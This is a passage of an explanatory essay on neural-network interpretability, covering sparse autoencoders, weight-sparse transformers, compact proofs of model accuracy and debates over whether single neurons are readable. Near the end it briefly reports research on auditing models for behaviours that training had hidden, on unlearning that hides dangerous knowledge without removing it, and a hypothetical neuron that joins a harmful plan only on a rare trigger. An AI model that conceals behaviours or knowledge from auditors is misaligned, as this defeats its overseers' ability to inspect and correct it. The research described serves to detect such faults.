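Other problems were harder to measure. Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams got different dictionaries from the same network, and that a feature which seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. In practical tasks such as lie detection, the features generally worked no better than simpler methods. Autoencoders can also score well on common measures when fitted to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, so a good score doesn't prove that the features describe something the network learned.

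### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers can train a network to be less tangled from the start instead of untangling a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each table to zero after each training step. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

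They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the network must choose between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other part of the network frozen at its average value. A circuit is a set of neurons and other small parts, with the connections between them. It had to reach a loss of 0.15 nats, which typically means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Guessing would give a loss of 0.69.

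At the same loss on ordinary code, the sparse networks' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense networks. One sparse circuit, with nine connections, closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The sign of that value determines which mark the network predicts.

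In the opposite test, Gao and colleagues froze only each circuit's few parts, which severely damaged performance on the tasks. The circuits were therefore sufficient and necessary for these tasks, though some of their parts also did other things elsewhere. The quotation-mark circuit uses nine of the 41 connections that its two neurons and attention channels have.

An explanation this detailed can predict mistakes. Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "opening bracket" signal over the text so far, then checking whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, everything else counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens averages 0.2, so the circuit correctly predicts two closing brackets. If the list grows to 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1 and the circuit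 predicts only one. Gao and colleagues tested long lists and found that the complete network made this mistake, as did dense networks of similar ability.

The researchers varied the number of weights to measure how much accuracy a network loses when it is made more readable. With the total number of weight positions fixed, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the network less accurate. When they kept the number of nonzero weights fixed and added more positions, the network became more accurate and its circuits smaller. With more positions to choose from, the same number of connections can form a better pattern. The description length grows only a little, since doubling the number of positions adds about one bit per nonzero weight.

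*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers could be explained individually, far more than in dense networks.

So far this works only for small networks and simple behaviour. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple and fully worked them out, spending about a day on each. They have not been able to keep the networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They have also begun training sparse networks to imitate existing dense ones, with a translator between the two at each layer, but those results are preliminary.

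### Proofs that count what an explanation leaves out

In the circuit tests, the researchers freeze the unexplained parts at their average values. A stricter test is to assume that those parts do as much harm as possible. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used this test to turn explanations into mathematical guarantees.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. One sentence explains how the networks do this: attention goes mostly to the largest number, and the network copies whatever gets the most attention. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one lower, so a 50 next to three 49s gets about 53% of the attention, while a 50 next to three 40s gets nearly all of it. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about seven, which matters only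 when all four numbers are that small. This happens in roughly one sequence in 7,000.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. A program can prove a network's accuracy by running it on all of them, without any explanation. With an explanation, a program can check far fewer cases, but it has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out:

| How the proof works | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
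|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the network into three paths and check each exhaustively | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation of each path | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third is 16 times shorter than the second and loses another 25 points. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they measure an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

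The networks were right 99.9% of the time, so the weaker guarantees reflect gaps in the explanation rather than mistakes by the networks. Those gaps look harmless in an ordinary test. When Gross and colleagues set to zero the part of attention that depends on a number's position, accuracy stayed at 99.9%. But a proof that doesn't account for how the small leftover effects combine has to assume that they all add up in the same direction. If 100 leftover terms each add or subtract 0.1 at random, their total is typically about 1, but the worst case is 10. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to proofs for larger networks, which have many more parts where such errors can build up.

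### Are single neurons readable after all?

Work on sparse autoencoders and sparse networks started from the belief that ordinary neurons are unreadable. Important evidence came from a 2023 OpenAI project in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* notes that these explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

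Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since changed his mind, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had mistaken the effects of bad tools and bad descriptions for superposition. The best-known example was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V shapes. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, about 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and he warns that they depend on the choice of thresholds.

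The rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*, because the model, the tools and the criterion all changed. In a closer comparison, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata went back to the largest version of GPT-2 with modern tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is only about two percentage points, so the main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning.

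Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture". The worry is reasonable, because a person who looks hard enough can find something in common among almost any set of pictures. A description is informative only if it also rules things out. "V shapes" passes this test, since the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes move its activation in the opposite direction.

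Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model by using them to predict when the neurons activate. AI agents wrote the descriptions. Given only a description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text rarely resembles those passages. In a harder test, the second model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation word by word. Where the neuron was strongly active, replacing its activations with these estimates undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it.

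Tigges and colleagues also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2 nats, that would be about 0.06 nats, nearly as much as the increase from the tenfold cut in computing. A description of only the strong activations therefore covers most of what a neuron does but leaves out something the network uses.

Research at Anthropic helps to explain how a neuron can respond to seemingly unrelated inputs and still be interpretable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the network's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds both to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to questions about the Gospels, and in both cases it adds "John" to the output. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated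 concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that it takes about as few neurons as autoencoder features to describe a model's computations. If that holds widely, researchers can skip the autoencoder and the errors it introduces.

These results are good evidence that many neurons have short, useful descriptions, but a list of descriptions doesn't yet explain the whole network. At 20 words each, descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2 would total about six million words. That is hundreds of times shorter than the network's weights, but still too long for anyone to keep in mind, and it would leave out how the neurons work together. There are about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many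 neurons. But those neurons mostly represented related concepts, which should make the fact easier to trace.

The errors may also add up. Tigges and colleagues' figure of 73% is for one neuron at a time. If someone replaced every neuron with an estimate based on its description, each layer would receive slightly wrong inputs from the layer before, and the result could be much worse than that figure suggests.

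### Whether a readable model can be useful

Some people doubt that any of this can work for the most capable systems. The comments on the forum post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* include a proposed rule credited to the writer gwern: "Any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to be useful."

This is false as a general rule, since the bail scorecard and the one-line formula for product choices each did about as well as far larger models. A commenter who called the rule an exaggeration suggested that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of what people can. That claim is much harder to refute, because such a system would presumably have to store a great many independent facts, and nobody has built a readable model of anything like that scope. But the best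 sparse networks became both more accurate and more readable as they grew, so there is no sign yet of a fixed limit.

Another commenter answered gwern's rule by citing video-game engines and Pixar's rendering software as large, useful models of the world that people can understand, though no one person understands all of either. But people wrote those programs piece by piece, and nobody knows how to write a program that predicts language as well as a trained network does.

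The post itself argues that models based on logic or probability seem easier to understand than neural networks to many people largely because their parts have familiar labels. A typical example is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which makes the pavement wet, which makes it slippery. If we replace "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings, the mathematics stays the same, but we have to find out what each part stands for, just as we do with a neuron.

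This seems right for a large model learned from data, but less so for the small models that people use. In the rule list for re-arrest, every quantity is an input such as age, so anyone can check what it means. The asteroids in an ephemeris have names, and an astronomer can point a telescope at them. Models are harder to understand when they contain hidden quantities that a computer has generated. As one commenter notes, a probabilistic model with five unlabelled numbers is clearly easier to understand than a network with 5,000, but nobody could understand either if they had a trillion and a quadrillion.

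Other commenters replied that structure matters as well as size. Researchers would learn a great deal from finding that a network does Bayesian inference on some enormous diagram, even if they didn't understand the diagram. Someone who builds a probabilistic model knows from the start that it does this kind of inference. Researchers have found that transformers trained on small random sources do something close to Bayesian inference. Gao and colleagues' results also support the argument, since their sparse and dense networks predicted code equally well but had circuits of very different sizes.

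Even when good structure makes any particular prediction easier to follow, a model's size limits how much of it anyone can check. Each passage in RETRO's store of two trillion tokens is readable, but one person would need more than 11,000 years to read them all without a break.

The last objection is that training a network to be readable takes too much computing. Gao and colleagues say that their sparse networks are extremely inefficient and unlikely ever to match the leading models. Estimates put the computing needed at 100 to 1,000 times that of ordinary training, though one of the developers considers this pessimistic because the team made little effort to be efficient. By the scaling formula, wasting 99% of the computing would raise the 100-billion-parameter model's loss by about 0.17 nats per token, and wasting 99.9% would raise it by about 0.33. Companies competing to build the best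 model are unlikely to accept that, but a readable model one or two generations behind the best could still teach researchers a lot about how such models work.

The effect on accuracy also depends on the constraint. Forcing a network into a structure that doesn't suit the problem makes it less accurate, but a suitable structure can help, as the mixture of familiar theories did in the gambling experiments. Nobody knows of a comparable structure for language.

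### Understanding a model and understanding the world

Dubova and colleagues distinguish between understanding a model and understanding the world through it. Either is possible without the other. Gross and colleagues understand in great detail how their small transformers find the largest of four numbers, but this taught them nothing new about the numbers themselves. Similarly, the rule that this week's flu figure will equal last week's is easy to understand, but it doesn't explain why flu spreads.

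Binz and colleagues did not know how Centaur's parameters produced its predictions, but they used the model to work out how people weigh experts' ratings.

Even a perfect explanation of a network shows a scientist only what the network has learned. The transformer that Liu and colleagues trained on 100 past positions of a planet had learned to fit ellipses, so a complete account of it would have led an astronomer to Kepler's laws but not to Newton's. An engineer deciding whether to trust a network, however, needs to know how the network itself works, including any mistakes it has learned.

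### Finding one fault and ruling out all faults

An engineer can use a very incomplete explanation to find a fault in a network. Gao and colleagues understood only a few connections in their network when they predicted the mistake it makes on long lists, and they confirmed the prediction by running the network on such lists. If the explanation had been wrong, the prediction would have failed and they would have lost an afternoon of work.

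In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) similarly compared a model's neurons before and after extra training, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden in the model. They also tested methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and found that most seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at recognising harmful text.

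In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that the company's team used to aim mainly at fully understanding networks but now concentrates on work that can improve safety within about 18 months, such as investigating why a model misbehaved. One reason is that this work has become more urgent as newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

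Ruling out every fault is much harder, because a fault may lie in what the explanation omits. An explanation that accounts for 99% of a network's performance on ordinary text may miss behaviour that appears only after one rare phrase, since that behaviour hardly affects the average. Nanda gives the example of a neuron that detects pointed objects but also forms part of a harmful plan when it is active alongside a neuron for socks. Describing each neuron correctly but separately would not reveal the plan.

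A proof can rule some things out, because it covers every input and allows for the worst case in the parts it doesn't explain. Gross and colleagues' second proof shows that a typical network of theirs gets at most about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences wrong. The true number is about 13,000, and the proof doesn't identify which sequences those are. To show that a particular mistake never happens, an engineer would need a proof about that mistake. For a network the size of a modern language model, nobody yet knows how to write one that is both short enough to check and strong enough to be useful.
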